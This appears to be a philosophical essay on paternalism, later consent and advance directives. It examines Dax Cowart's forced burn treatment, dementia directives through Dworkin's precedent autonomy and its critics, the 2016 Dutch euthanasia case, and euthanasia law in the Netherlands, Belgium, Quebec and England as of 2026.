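Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that a person's later consent can justify an interference, because by consenting she gives up the right it would otherwise violate. Gerald Dworkin similarly compares parental paternalism to a bet that the children will one day see that their parents were right to restrict them, in a passage quoted in *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015).

This justification is attractive because it relies on the person's own verdict. If Ben later thanks the people who rescued him, it would be odd for anyone else to complain on his behalf. But his rescuers have to act before they know what he will say. If the justification depends on his actually consenting later, nobody can tell at the time whether the rescue is permissible. If a reasonable prediction of consent is enough, the rescue is justified even if he never consents, and his own verdict no longer decides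 the matter.

Later consent can't justify killing Ana, because she would not be alive to give it. Her killer could say only that she would have come to approve if she had lived, meaning that in her misery she would have wished someone had killed her earlier.

A person can be pleased with a result without approving of the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and wins four times as much. The child may be happy to have the money and still think that the parent should never have taken the risk. Ben could likewise be glad to be alive and still object to what his rescuers did.

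### Approval that the interference produces

An interference can also create the approval that is supposed to justify it. Howard discusses an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement would do nothing to justify the treatment. The psychiatrist can explain why she will be glad of it only by saying that he will have given it to her.

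Howard's other example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who described an old circus clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could perhaps have predicted his son's gratitude, but that hardly gave him permission to break the boy's legs.

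One possible repair is to count only consent that doesn't depend on the interference. The man on the bridge passes this test if he would have agreed to our stopping him as soon as he learned about the damage, whether or not we had touched him. But Ben can't pass it, since he will be alive to approve only if someone rescues him. The test would also rule out much ordinary education. As Howard points out, a child may love music only because her parents made her take piano lessons, but she can then give reasons for valuing music that have nothing to do with the lessons.

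A weaker test would be whether the person's approval responds to how their life goes. If Ben's doctors gave him a drug that made him content with anything, he would approve of the rescue however badly his life went, so we would learn nothing from his approval. If he is glad because his pain has eased and he has made friends, he would probably have felt differently had neither happened. His approval then depends on the rescue, but the rescue didn't guarantee it.

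Howard proposes comparing the attitudes the person would have under each option. An interference has strong support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its absence. The clown's case fails this test, because he would also have been glad to grow up with healthy legs. His gratitude may also be adaptive, since his father deliberately narrowed his options. However, Howard's comparison can't be completed for Ben, who will not regret the absence of a rescue if he is dead.

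### A preference about which preference to satisfy

The philosopher John Davis suggests another repair. When a person has two conflicting preferences, she may have a third about which of them others should satisfy, and Davis thinks that respecting her autonomy means following this third preference. In his view, she need not have it when they act, because we can respect a wish long before or after someone has it, just as we can celebrate an event long after it happens.

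Suppose Ben refuses treatment during an episode of psychosis and recovers two months later. He then wants to be alive, and he also wants his doctors to have acted on his recovered judgement rather than on his refusal. The second preference is more informative than the first because it is about whose judgement should have prevailed. The child with the college fund might have no such preference for the gambling parent's judgement.

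But Ben may have a third preference now too, which he might express as "Follow what I want today, whatever I come to want later." We then have two conflicting preferences about how to settle the original conflict. Davis's answer depends on competence. The later preference may be decisive if the person's competence is increasing, and the earlier one if it is declining. This seems right for psychosis, but it doesn't help if Ben is equally competent at both times.

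Brainwashing also remains a problem. A thorough enough treatment could make Rawls's patient prefer that her psychiatrist had followed her new preferences rather than her old ones, so Davis's third preference needs the same protection against manipulation as ordinary consent.

### Being glad of a choice without having had a reason to make it

A person's later gladness may not give her a reason to act now, even when nobody has manipulated her. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that she had it, and her gladness will be reasonable. Yet she ought to wait, because her life will go much better if she becomes a mother later.

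The girl's reasoning would be sound if we should already have any reasonable preference that we reasonably expect to have later, provided we won't be in a worse position to judge by then. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom we love. Once the girl has a child, her love makes it reasonable to prefer a life that contains that child. She has no such love before the child exists, so the preference would not be reasonable yet.

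One might object that the girl will be glad whatever she does, so her future gladness cancels out. Harman replies that we would then expect both choices to be reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen isn't. We also can't settle such cases by asking which choice would make someone more glad. Mary has four children and is barely coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so intensely that she would be much gladder to have had it than to have stopped at four.

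Harman still thinks that future gladness is usually evidence in favour of a choice. If she works on a paper instead of seeing a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence when it comes from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Howard thinks that a prediction of gladness never supports a choice by itself.

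Ben's gladness could be of either kind. If he enjoys his days in year three because his pain is gone, his gladness is good evidence that living was worthwhile. If he is glad mainly because he has a baby daughter and can't bear to imagine a world without her, his gladness is weaker evidence that he had a reason to live through this year.

A preference-satisfaction theorist can resist this distinction. Harman acknowledges that on a desire-satisfaction view, the desires a person will have satisfied help determine what she should do. Ben's +4 a year then counts whether it comes from relief or from love. But the theorist must also count Mary's love for a fifth child, which might outweigh everything the family would lose.

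Harman leaves open whether, conversely, someone can reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way she should care about. If so, Ana's wish to have died may also be a poor guide, because her misery could make it reasonable for her to reject the choice to live even if that choice was right when she made it.

### Dax Cowart

In the summer of 1973, Dax Cowart, a former Air Force pilot aged 25, was with his father when leaking propane exploded near their car. The explosion killed his father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and most of his fingers. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) reports that he spent fourteen months in treatment, six in hospital and eight in a rehabilitation facility. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop and let him die. His mother consented to the treatment, and the doctors continued even after a psychiatrist found that he was capable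 of deciding for himself.

Cowart later became a lawyer. In 1996 he discussed his case in public with Robert Burt, a law professor. In the edited transcript, Cowart and Burt's *Confronting Death*, he says that he is happier than most people, that he writes poetry and has learned karate, and that he was wrong about what his life would be like. But he is not glad that the doctors treated him by force. He says that under identical circumstances, even knowing everything he has learned since, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die.

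He died of cancer in 2019, aged 71. A tribute from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that he found his later life meaningful but always maintained that he should have been allowed to refuse treatment. The law and ethics of medicine have since moved towards his view. The bioethicist Winslade calls it axiomatic that a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment, even if it would save his life.

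Many people take the case to show that an interference can be good for someone and still be wrong. That is probably correct, but Cowart's own statements are more complicated. He said his main reason for refusing was the pain, and his expected quality of life was "a distant second". His mistake about his later life therefore didn't undermine his main reason. It also took about seven years for his life to become really worth living, and during that time he tried more than once to kill himself.

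Suppose, using invented figures, that the fourteen months of treatment had a total strength of −50, the next six years −4 each, and the 39 years after that +4 each. The sum is −50 − 24 + 156 = +82, so simple addition strongly favours the treatment. It would favour letting him die only if the fourteen months were worse than −132. Cowart may have thought they were, in which case he disagreed with the doctors about what was good for him. He also seems to have thought that the decision was his, whatever the total.

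Theories of later consent do not justify treating Cowart against his will. He approved of the result but still rejected the decision to treat him, like the child whose parent gambled with the college fund. Davis's proposal does not justify the treatment either, because Cowart was competent when he refused it and later wanted his refusal to have been honored.

Other survivors judge differently. Gerrek describes Andrea Rubin, who suffered burns to 58 per cent of her body in 2014. Doctors kept her sedated for about two months, while her friends begged them to let her die and her father consented to treatment. Rubin says her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but the doctors would have been wrong to act on it. She believes she could not make medical decisions until weeks after the sedation ended, and she doubts other patients with such burns can do so early on.

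Gerrek also cites interviews by Brewster and colleagues with people who had survived burns covering 61 per cent of their bodies on average. None thought that withdrawing support would have been right for them, and all were comfortable with the decisions made while they were in intensive care. This is evidence for treating patients in the first days, when few can decide, but much weaker evidence for overruling a patient for months after a psychiatrist has found him competent. The interviews also leave out everyone who died.

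Burt looked for a middle course between accepting a refusal of treatment at once and ignoring it. He thought doctors should ask a patient like Cowart why he wants to die, argue with him if necessary, and make sure he knows what blind and disabled people can do. Cowart's mother recalled him saying that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner. Cowart agreed that doctors may question and even confront a patient, but he and Burt differed about how long this could go on. Cowart would allow no more than a day for someone in pain like his, and weeks or perhaps months, but not years, for someone without such pain.

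Better care might have made force unnecessary. Cowart at first refused an operation on his hands because earlier surgery had been so painful. A medical student visited him every day and talked it over with him, and the director of the burn ward promised to control the pain. Cowart then agreed, and the director kept his promise. Cowart doubted that pain relief alone would have made him accept the rest of his treatment, but he said he might have been persuaded with less pain and much better support.

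### Whether Ana and Ben are symmetrical

Ana's and Ben's figures mirror each other, but killing Ana against her will would be a mistake nobody could correct, whereas if doctors keep Ben safe for a month, both he and they can reconsider at the end of it.

Even simple addition can reflect this difference. A month of Ben's bad year counts as −10/12, or about −0.83. If he changes his mind during that month and lives, his total is at least +10. If he doesn't, and nobody interferes further, it is about −0.83. A month's delay is therefore better for him than immediate death if the chance that he will change his mind is above about 8 per cent. Keeping him alive for all six years, whatever he comes to want, would need a much better forecast.

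Waiting is better for Ana than death, even if the bad course is certain, provided she can later refuse the treatment that keeps her alive. Killing her now would take away a year she wants in order to prevent years she could avoid herself.

But doctors may extend a temporary rescue. If they renew Ben's month twelve times, he loses the full 10. He also cannot really reconsider if nobody will act on his answer. Cowart asked to use a telephone to call a lawyer, and the hospital staff refused. A letter to his uncle that he dictated to a nurse ended up in his doctor's file. The psychiatrist eventually found him a lawyer, who visited once and never contacted him again. For many months, Cowart could change his mind but could not make anyone follow his decision. An argument that relies on Ben's freedom to reconsider should therefore require a fixed limit, an independent review and someone to speak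 for him.

We can use a similar case to test whether reversibility explains everything. Suppose that after this year Ana's illness will leave her fully conscious but unable to move or communicate. For five years she will want to die, and nobody will know. She could leave instructions for that time, but she refuses because she wants to live whatever happens. In this case, leaving her alive is almost as irreversible as killing her, and if the bad years are certain, her total is −10. If reversibility were the only difference between Ana and Ben, we would be permitted to kill her.

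Very few people would accept that. In an essay for Boston Review, the philosopher Frances Kamm argues that it is wrong to kill a patient who doesn't want to die, even if death would be in his interest. She thinks a doctor might sometimes withhold an experimental treatment from such a patient, because he has no right to it, but he has a right not to be killed. Ana's right not to be killed explains why the forecast isn't decisive, even when waiting can't help her.

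Ben has a right to control his own life, but the strength of his right against rescue depends on how much the rescue interferes with that control. Locking away his medicines for a night is a small interference, and treating him by force for fourteen months is a very serious one. Kamm thinks that a competent patient's right to refuse physical invasion is usually stronger than our interest in his well-being. So the difference between Ana and Ben is greatest when his rescue is brief and gentle, and it shrinks as the rescue becomes more like Cowart's treatment.

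### Whether a person may end her life for her own good

So far we have assumed that Ben has at least some claim to choose death if his choice is voluntary and death would be better for him. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman (1999) denies that anyone has a right to end his life solely to gain benefits or avoid harms.

Velleman accepts that we should usually defer to people about what is good for them, even when they are mistaken. His objection concerns the value of the person, which is different from what is good for the person and which he, following Kant, calls "dignity". Velleman argues that what is good for a person is worth wanting only out of concern for that person, so it matters only if the person matters. If Ben gives up his life to escape harm, he treats himself as something he can trade for goods that matter only because he does.

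On this view, Ben can't settle the question by saying that he has no such value, because he has no more authority on the value of persons than anyone else. Velleman compares the case with slavery. We think a person may not sell himself into slavery at any price, and our objection isn't only that it would be a bad bargain.

Kamm replies that a person whose whole life is focused on unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". She thinks very bad conditions can sometimes outweigh even the great value of being a rational agent. Her argument for assisted death starts from cases most people accept. With a patient's consent, a doctor may give morphine to relieve pain even if he foresees that it will cause death. He may also intend a lesser evil for the patient's greater good, for example by amputating a healthy leg to reach a tumour. Kamm concludes that if death can be the lesser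 evil, a doctor may sometimes intend it too.

Velleman answers that dignity isn't an honour that someone can decline, and that we can't weigh it against harms and benefits whose importance depends on it. But he reaches a similar conclusion about unbearable pain for a different reason. Such pain can destroy a person's ability to choose any aim except relief, and death may then be a way of respecting what he was. However, a patient in this state may no longer be fully able to make the decision. Cowart seems to be a counterexample, since he described his pain as beyond endurance and two psychiatrists still found him competent.

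The step from dependence to trading is also doubtful. Even if Ben's relief matters only because Ben matters, someone who cares about him could want his suffering to end for that reason. Velleman himself says that putting down a suffering cat can do it justice as well as being kind. If we can want death for the cat out of respect for it, Ben might want his own death without treating himself as worthless.

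Even if Velleman is right, it doesn't follow that we may stop Ben. Velleman says he isn't sure he would use force to prevent a suicide merely because it was wrong, since the wrongness of an act doesn't always permit others to interfere. His view more clearly implies that a total of −10 would not justify killing Ana. If a person may not trade her own life for a better balance of good and harm, other people certainly may not do it for her against her will.

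## Directives made in advance for a changed self

In the last version of her case, Ana refused to leave instructions for the years when she would be unable to speak. Other people leave such instructions, and some later seem to want the opposite. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes Rupina, who wrote while competent that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should not receive treatment for any potentially fatal condition. She knew that some people with dementia are content, but she did not want her life to end with a period of dementia.

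Rupina now has Alzheimer's and has lost much of her memory. She enjoys most of her days, still cares about many things, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. If she caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably save her, and without them she might well die. Her written wish is a now-for-then preference and her wish to go on living is a then-for-then preference, and doctors can't satisfy both.

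The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox legal view that whoever decides for a patient should follow her directive if she wrote one. If she didn't, they should work out what she would have chosen, or go by her best interests if that is impossible. This order suits a permanently unconscious patient, who has no present wishes that could conflict with her directive, but Rupina does have present wishes.

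### Precedent autonomy

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote on paternalism) is the best-known defender of directives like Rupina's. He defends them in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he starts by asking why we let competent people make choices that are bad for them. On what he calls the evidentiary view, we let them because each person usually knows her own interests best. This view would give directives little support, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

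Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because we let people act against what they think is good for them. A smoker may keep smoking while wishing he didn't, and a patient may give up a treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions.

On the integrity view, someone with serious dementia no longer has a right to autonomy, because she can't see a decision as part of a life organised around her values. She still has a right to have others act in her best interests. But she had a right to autonomy when she was competent, and that right protects decisions like how her life should end. Dworkin calls this earlier authority "precedent autonomy".

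Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Suppose he needs blood after an accident and pleads for it while still competent. Dworkin thinks we should give it to him, even if we are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has deranged him, and he will recover his reason if he survives, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy. In both cases the man wants blood now and will regret it later, so neither fact can explain the difference. Dworkin's explanation is that only the competent man can cancel his earlier decision by changing his mind.

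Under this principle, doctors who respect Rupina's autonomy must let her die even though she wants to live. Dworkin admits that the consequences are "austere". He allows that we might be unable to refuse her plea to live, or might have other good reasons to grant it, but insists that granting it would violate her autonomy. He also limits the principle to people who actually made a decision about the situation they are now in. Relatives can't invoke it merely because a patient used to love sport and would probably have hated being frail.

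Unlike Rupina, the Witness will recover, and if he is given blood he will have to live with that as the same believer who refused it. This may matter more than Dworkin allows. Dworkin thinks the recovery matters only because it confirms that the man never changed his mind while competent. But if the derangement were permanent, and the man were going to live contentedly for another ten years with no memory of his religion, many people who would withhold blood in Dworkin's case would probably hesitate.

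### Interests that outlast the memory of them

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added an argument about what is good for the patient. He distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which come from a person's judgements about what makes her life good. His example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin thought that if Margo had written a directive like Rupina's, following it would serve her more important interests, even though she had forgotten them.

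The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be a pity that Margo's old wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can put that right, so her carers should consider the woman in front of them. Dworkin has an answer, which is that some past interests can still be served. We can preserve a wooden boat for the sake of the dead sailor who loved it, though we cannot satisfy a woman's childhood interest in playing with dolls, because she would no longer enjoy it.

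Dworkin's answer shows that an old wish can still count, but not how much it should count in Rupina's case, because the dead sailor will not mind what happens to his boat, whereas Rupina would be awake and frightened while her doctors withheld the antibiotics.

Another objection is that people who write directives don't know what they are refusing. The philosopher Emily Walsh argues that dementia is a "transformative experience", one that changes the standards by which a person judges her life, and that many people wrongly expect it to be horrible. Someone who despises children's television may come to enjoy it. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that we can learn a lot about dementia by watching and talking to people who have it, and that many of them are not happy.

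They also point out that some people object to the condition itself, however it feels. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who writes that ending up as a contented viewer of the Teletubbies would be the "culmination" of dementia's horror for him and would not make it any less horrible. His wish is unconditional, like Rupina's, so evidence that people with dementia feel better than expected would not change it.

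Maya, who was paralysed in the diving accident, also came to want a life she had once rejected. But she could compare her new life with her old expectations and revise them. Wijsbek and Nys argue that a person with severe dementia has lost the abilities she would need to do this. Den Hartogh contrasts such a person with the biblical Saul, who gave up his old values when he became Paul. He thinks a person with dementia loses sight of her values without ever giving them up.

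This is a good reason not to treat Rupina's contentment as a considered rejection of her directive. But she can want to go on living without reconsidering her whole life, so her wish may count for something even though it isn't a change of mind in Dworkin's sense.

### How much capacity is enough

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that a patient's present interests can override her earlier ones only if she has some mental capacity, but she thinks Dworkin requires too much. His idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may keep only the ability to hold values, because her short-term memory is too poor for planning.

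Suppose a woman once valued independence above everything and asked not to live with dementia. She now has dementia and no longer cares about independence, but she loves her family and thinks helping people is important. Jaworska thinks these remaining values are enough to give the woman's present interests authority. The woman can't work out how to live by these values, but her carers can do that for her.

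The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets an even lower threshold for protecting a person's choices. She thinks controlling one's own experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy, so the choices of anyone who can still exercise their will deserve protection. A defender of Dworkin can agree that such control matters but deny that it matters as much as living by one's values.

Jaworska's view seems better than Dworkin's for patients like Rupina, who still values things. A woman's love for her daughter still seems to have authority even if she can't remember which day her daughter visits. But Jaworska's test depends on why the patient wants to live. If Rupina wants to see her family, her wish expresses a value. If she only panics when someone mentions death, her wish may not express a value, and we would need Shiffrin's broader view to give it authority.

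### Whether the author and the patient are the same person

Parfit's account of the psychological links between a person's earlier and later selves suggests a more radical objection. If dementia breaks nearly all of these links, perhaps the competent Rupina no longer exists, and her directive would then be an instruction from one person to let another die.

Wijsbek and Nys call this the "someone else problem". They accept that a woman who can't recognise herself in a mirror may no longer be a person in the philosophical sense, which requires abilities such as reasoning and memory. But they think she is still the same human being, and that her relatives are visiting her rather than a stranger who has replaced her. If human beings were essentially persons, a new human being would come into existence whenever dementia destroyed a person, which seems absurd.

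Others have tried to defend directives even if the psychological links between the earlier and later selves break. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested that a person has something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, much as she has a say over her corpse. This is hard to accept when the successor is conscious. McMahan thinks that the same individual survives but that her earlier and later selves have little reason to care about each other. He still favours the earlier self in a conflict, because she is rational and autonomous and her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Jaworska answers that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the present patient's survival is at stake.

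Buchanan also argued that a directive loses authority as psychological continuity weakens. The legal scholar Alasdair Maclean compared someone who writes a directive to a parent, who may make decisions for a child but not against the child's interests. Dowie (2024) replies in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* that neither proposal follows even if Parfit is right about identity. Brain damage breaks psychological continuity in nearly everyone before they die, though perhaps only for seconds. If such a break cancelled earlier refusals, hardly any dying person would have a right to refuse treatment.

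Dowie makes a similar point about surgery. An operation may cause brain damage that leaves a patient with no psychological link to the person who agreed to it, but we don't conclude that nobody can consent to surgery. As for Maclean's comparison, adults who lose capacity do not become children in law. Someone deciding for a spouse is a closer parallel, and in many places must follow what the spouse had decided.

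These replies work well against the idea that broken continuity always cancels a directive. They work less well for Rupina, because the examples mostly involve people who are unconscious or about to die and so have no opposing wish. Dowie accepts that a patient with no link to her earlier self should make the decision herself if she still can.

The charge of paternalism also depends on identity. If Rupina is now someone else, a doctor who gives her antibiotics doesn't override anyone's choice about their own life, and protects her from another person's instructions. The treatment is paternalistic only if she is the same person who wrote the directive, and in that case the argument from identity gives no reason to set the directive aside.

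### What is good for the present patient

Hawkins assumes that Rupina is the same individual throughout and asks only what would be good for her. Hawkins argues that treating her with antibiotics would be good for her, because desires a person no longer has do not help determine her present good. This leaves open whether respect for her autonomy might still require doctors to follow the directive.

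Hawkins argues that the fact that Rupina formed her old desire autonomously does not show that satisfying it is good for her, because people often get what they autonomously wanted and find, by their own standards, that they are no better off.

One might instead treat the earlier Rupina as a separate self with her own interests. Hawkins tests this idea with the case of Fariya, who longed to publish her poems, then lost interest and became an ambitious literary critic. If a friend published the old poems now, they would damage her new career. It seems clear that the friend would harm her, and we reach that conclusion by ignoring what the poet wanted, not by weighing the poet's interests against the critic's.

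Den Hartogh could object that Fariya gave up her old ambition while she was competent, and Rupina did not. But Hawkins has another example, in which a charity can give a sum of money to one of two strangers. If both are alive and would benefit equally, neither has a better claim. If one is dead and the money could only fulfil his surviving wishes, the living stranger's claim seems far stronger. The dead man, like Rupina, never changed his mind, so the objection does not apply to this example. So if we treat Rupina's past self like a separate individual, we should probably give that self's interests less weight than those of the living patient.

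Dworkin's own argument appeals to Rupina's life as a whole. He compares its last stage to the last scene of a play, which can spoil everything before it. Hawkins denies that we have a reason to do something for someone's sake just because it would improve her life in this sense. A person's life story might be more coherent if she died at the right moment, but we would not usually think that an early death did her a favour.

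A preference-satisfaction theorist can't so easily dismiss the importance of a life as a whole. If Rupina strongly wanted her life to have a certain shape, that shape mattered to her, not only to someone telling her story. This is compatible with Bykvist's view that a person's attitudes to other times in their life can make the life as a whole better or worse. Hawkins seems right about what would be good for Rupina during the coming years, but less clearly right about what would make her life as a whole go best.

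### How preference theory can support either side

Suppose antibiotics would give Rupina three more years. While competent, she wanted not to live through any of those years, with a strength of −6 per year. She now wants to be alive in all of them, with a strength of +4 per year. If death scores 0, the total for treatment depends on the rule we use.

| Rule | Total for treatment |
|---|---|
| Count only wishes she has at the time they are about (Hare) | +12 |
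| Count both wishes equally | 12 − 18 = −6 |
| Halve the present wish because she understands less | 6 − 18 = −12 |
| Halve the earlier wish because she had never experienced dementia | 12 − 9 = +3 |

Woien (2007), in *Conflicting Preferences and Advance Directives*, defends the earlier wish. She accepts that a person may well feel the present wish more intensely. But most preference theorists count informed desires, and she concludes that a desire's strength depends partly on how well informed it is. A patient with dementia may not know what lies ahead, realise that she no longer recognises her children, or remember that she once firmly rejected such a life. Woien therefore counts the patient's earlier wish as the stronger one.

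Woien borrows a method from Richard Arneson to deal with the conflict. We rank all of a person's past, present and future preferences together, and satisfy whichever would rank highest if she were fully rational. On this view, following the directive respects the patient's precedent autonomy and is also best for her.

How strongly a person wants something is separate from how well informed she is about it. She can know everything about two brands of soap and hardly care which she gets, or be mistaken about a lump in her neck and desperately want it removed. A theorist may have good reasons to ignore badly informed wishes, but then she is no longer weighing wishes by strength. If she treats understanding as part of strength, she will have to count a baby's wish for its pain to stop as weak, however much the baby is suffering.

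It also matters whether the missing information would change the wish. The man who wanted cherry pie would have refused it if he had known about his allergy. It is much less clear that Rupina would stop wanting to live if someone told her she had forgotten her son's name. To find out what she would want if she understood her whole situation, we have to imagine her without dementia. But then we are consulting the competent Rupina, whose opinion we already had, and in effect counting that opinion twice.

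The competent Rupina also lacked some information, since she had never lived with dementia, and knowing that some patients are happy is different from being one of them. If we therefore halve the weight of her earlier wish, the total becomes positive. So we can't use the figures to settle the dispute until we have decided which kind of ignorance matters and whether wishes she no longer has should count at all.

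### The Dutch case of 2016

Rupina and Margo are useful examples partly because they are so contented, but a real patient in the Netherlands, whom Wijsbek and Nys give the pseudonym Mrs Cornel, was not. She had seen her mother spend twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When doctors diagnosed her with the disease in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still to some degree competent. She added that she definitely did not want to enter an institution for people with dementia.

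In January 2015, she replaced the first part with a request for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. This condition was odd because the document would matter most when she could no longer judge. Wijsbek and Nys explain that the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm such requests just before euthanasia, and that her geriatrician had told her so. She also signed a form accepting that a doctor might act on her request even if she had changed her mind by then. In John Davis's terms, this was a preference about which of her preferences others should follow.

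She moved to a nursing home in March 2016, against her earlier wishes. She often wandered the corridors at night looking for her husband, and she cried a great deal. By Wijsbek and Nys's account, she told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when her doctor, Marinou Arends, asked three times whether to help her die, she never agreed. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' official case report, *decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*, adds that when dying came up, she answered several times, "Not now though, it's not that bad yet."

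Arends consulted two independent doctors, and everyone involved agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably. On the day of the euthanasia, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and later gave her more by injection. While Arends was giving the next drug, Mrs Cornel sat up. Her family held her, and Arends gave her the rest. Arends first described the movement as physical resistance. Arends later called it a reflex, and an anaesthetist supported that interpretation.

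The review committee found that Arends had not acted with due care. The directive had two possible readings, and because death is irreversible, the committee thought Arends should have followed the narrower one, in which Mrs Cornel expected to make the request herself. It also criticised Arends for giving the sedative secretly and for not stopping when Mrs Cornel sat up. It reasoned that even a patient who doesn't understand euthanasia may be able to decide whether she wants a needle in her arm.

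Arends became the first doctor to face trial for an alleged breach of the 2002 euthanasia law. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2020. According to the court's summary of its ruling (Dutch Supreme Court, 2020), a doctor may follow a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia. The request must specifically cover that situation, but doctors may use other evidence of what the patient intended to interpret it.

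The court also held that a patient's later words or behaviour can prevent euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she described. In a separate disciplinary case, a tribunal had given Arends a warning, partly because it saw no room to interpret the directive. The Dutch Supreme Court set that decision aside, although its ruling had no legal consequences for Arends (*Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020).

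The medical association's old rule makes the court's flexible reading more plausible, because it explains why Mrs Cornel wrote as if she would make the final request. But it also means she signed the document expecting someone to ask her. When Arends did ask, she said no. By then she no longer understood the word "euthanasia", so it is hard to know what she meant. Her wish to die was just as hard to interpret, because she may have wanted death, or only an end to her fear, or her husband back.

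Wijsbek and Nys support the ruling because, in their view, Mrs Cornel's directive and her suffering both supported ending her life. The case is a poor test of Dworkin's theory because death seemed to serve her experiential interests too, whereas Rupina's are served by staying alive.

### The law in late 2026

Rupina could not lawfully receive euthanasia in the Netherlands, however clear her directive was, because she isn't suffering unbearably. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* explains that, under the 2002 law, a competent person aged 16 or over can write a request that replaces a spoken one if she later can't express her will. The doctor must still meet every other legal requirement, and the Supreme Court saw reason for the doctor to consult two independent doctors rather than one.

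After the ruling, the review committees changed their guidance for doctors. A doctor no longer has to agree the time and manner of death with a patient who can't understand the discussion, and may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to become agitated. The committees last updated their code on 1 January 2026. Patients still have no right to euthanasia, and a doctor may always decline.

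Few doctors act on such directives. The *Jaarverslag 2025* of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the Dutch euthanasia review committees, lists 10,341 reported cases of euthanasia in 2025. Dementia was the ground in 499 of them, and in all but seven of those the patient was still competent to make the request. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house, remarked on a similarly small number for 2024, given how many people have written directives about dementia.

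According to DutchNews.nl (2020), most doctors advise people who want to avoid advanced dementia to choose euthanasia at "five to 12", while they can still ask for it. Someone who follows this advice may give up a good year of life because she can't rely on anyone to act later. A firmer guarantee that doctors would follow her advance directive would let her live through that year, but it would also commit them to killing a patient who might by then resist.

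In October 2026, Belgium's government was still deciding how to handle this conflict. Belgian law currently accepts advance requests for euthanasia only from people who later become irreversibly unconscious, and the Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie counted six such cases among 4,486 in 2025. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* (2026) reports that the justice minister has drafted an extension to dementia. Under the draft, doctors would not go ahead if the patient later refused or showed signs of resisting. The Vooruit party, also in the government, wants people to be confident that doctors will respect their directives.

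Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical assistance in dying since October 2024, but doctors there must respect a later refusal. Under this kind of rule, a doctor can do something irreversible only if the patient's earlier and later wishes agree, or at least don't conflict. A good argument for it is that nobody has to decide which self has authority over the other, although the rule gives up some precedent autonomy.

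Refusing treatment is different. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal binding. This includes a refusal of life-saving treatment if the patient put it in writing, had it witnessed and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk. The refusal lapses if she has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes things she does after losing capacity, which we would need to know in Rupina's case.

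Wijsbek and Nys defend the distinction between the two kinds of directive. They argue that a doctor who treats a patient against her will violates her autonomy, but a doctor who declines to kill her doesn't, because nobody has a right to be killed by a doctor. That seems right for competent patients. But giving Rupina antibiotics would go against her past will and with her present one, and the distinction doesn't settle which of the two counts.

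### Directives for an illness from which people recover

Woien compares the author of a dementia directive to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to ignore his pleas when he heard the sirens. Unlike a person with dementia, Ulysses recovers once he has sailed past the sirens, and can then say whether his crew did the right thing. Some people with mental illness can also judge afterward how they were treated. They write self-binding directives, which ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

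Suppose Ben's wish to die comes from an illness that returns every few years. Between episodes he is glad to be alive, and he writes a directive for doctors to admit him to hospital the next time he stops sleeping and begins to talk about dying. Unlike Rupina, he has already been in the state he is writing about. He can also revise the directive after each episode if he thinks the doctors acted too soon or treated him badly.

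Ben's later approval is also better evidence than most later consent. He approved of the treatment before the episode began, so his approval afterwards isn't simply a product of the treatment. In Rawls's example, the psychiatrist gave the patient a new belief and then relied on the approval it produced. If the doctors are wrong to admit Ben, he usually loses some weeks of freedom, which is serious but leaves him able to complain.

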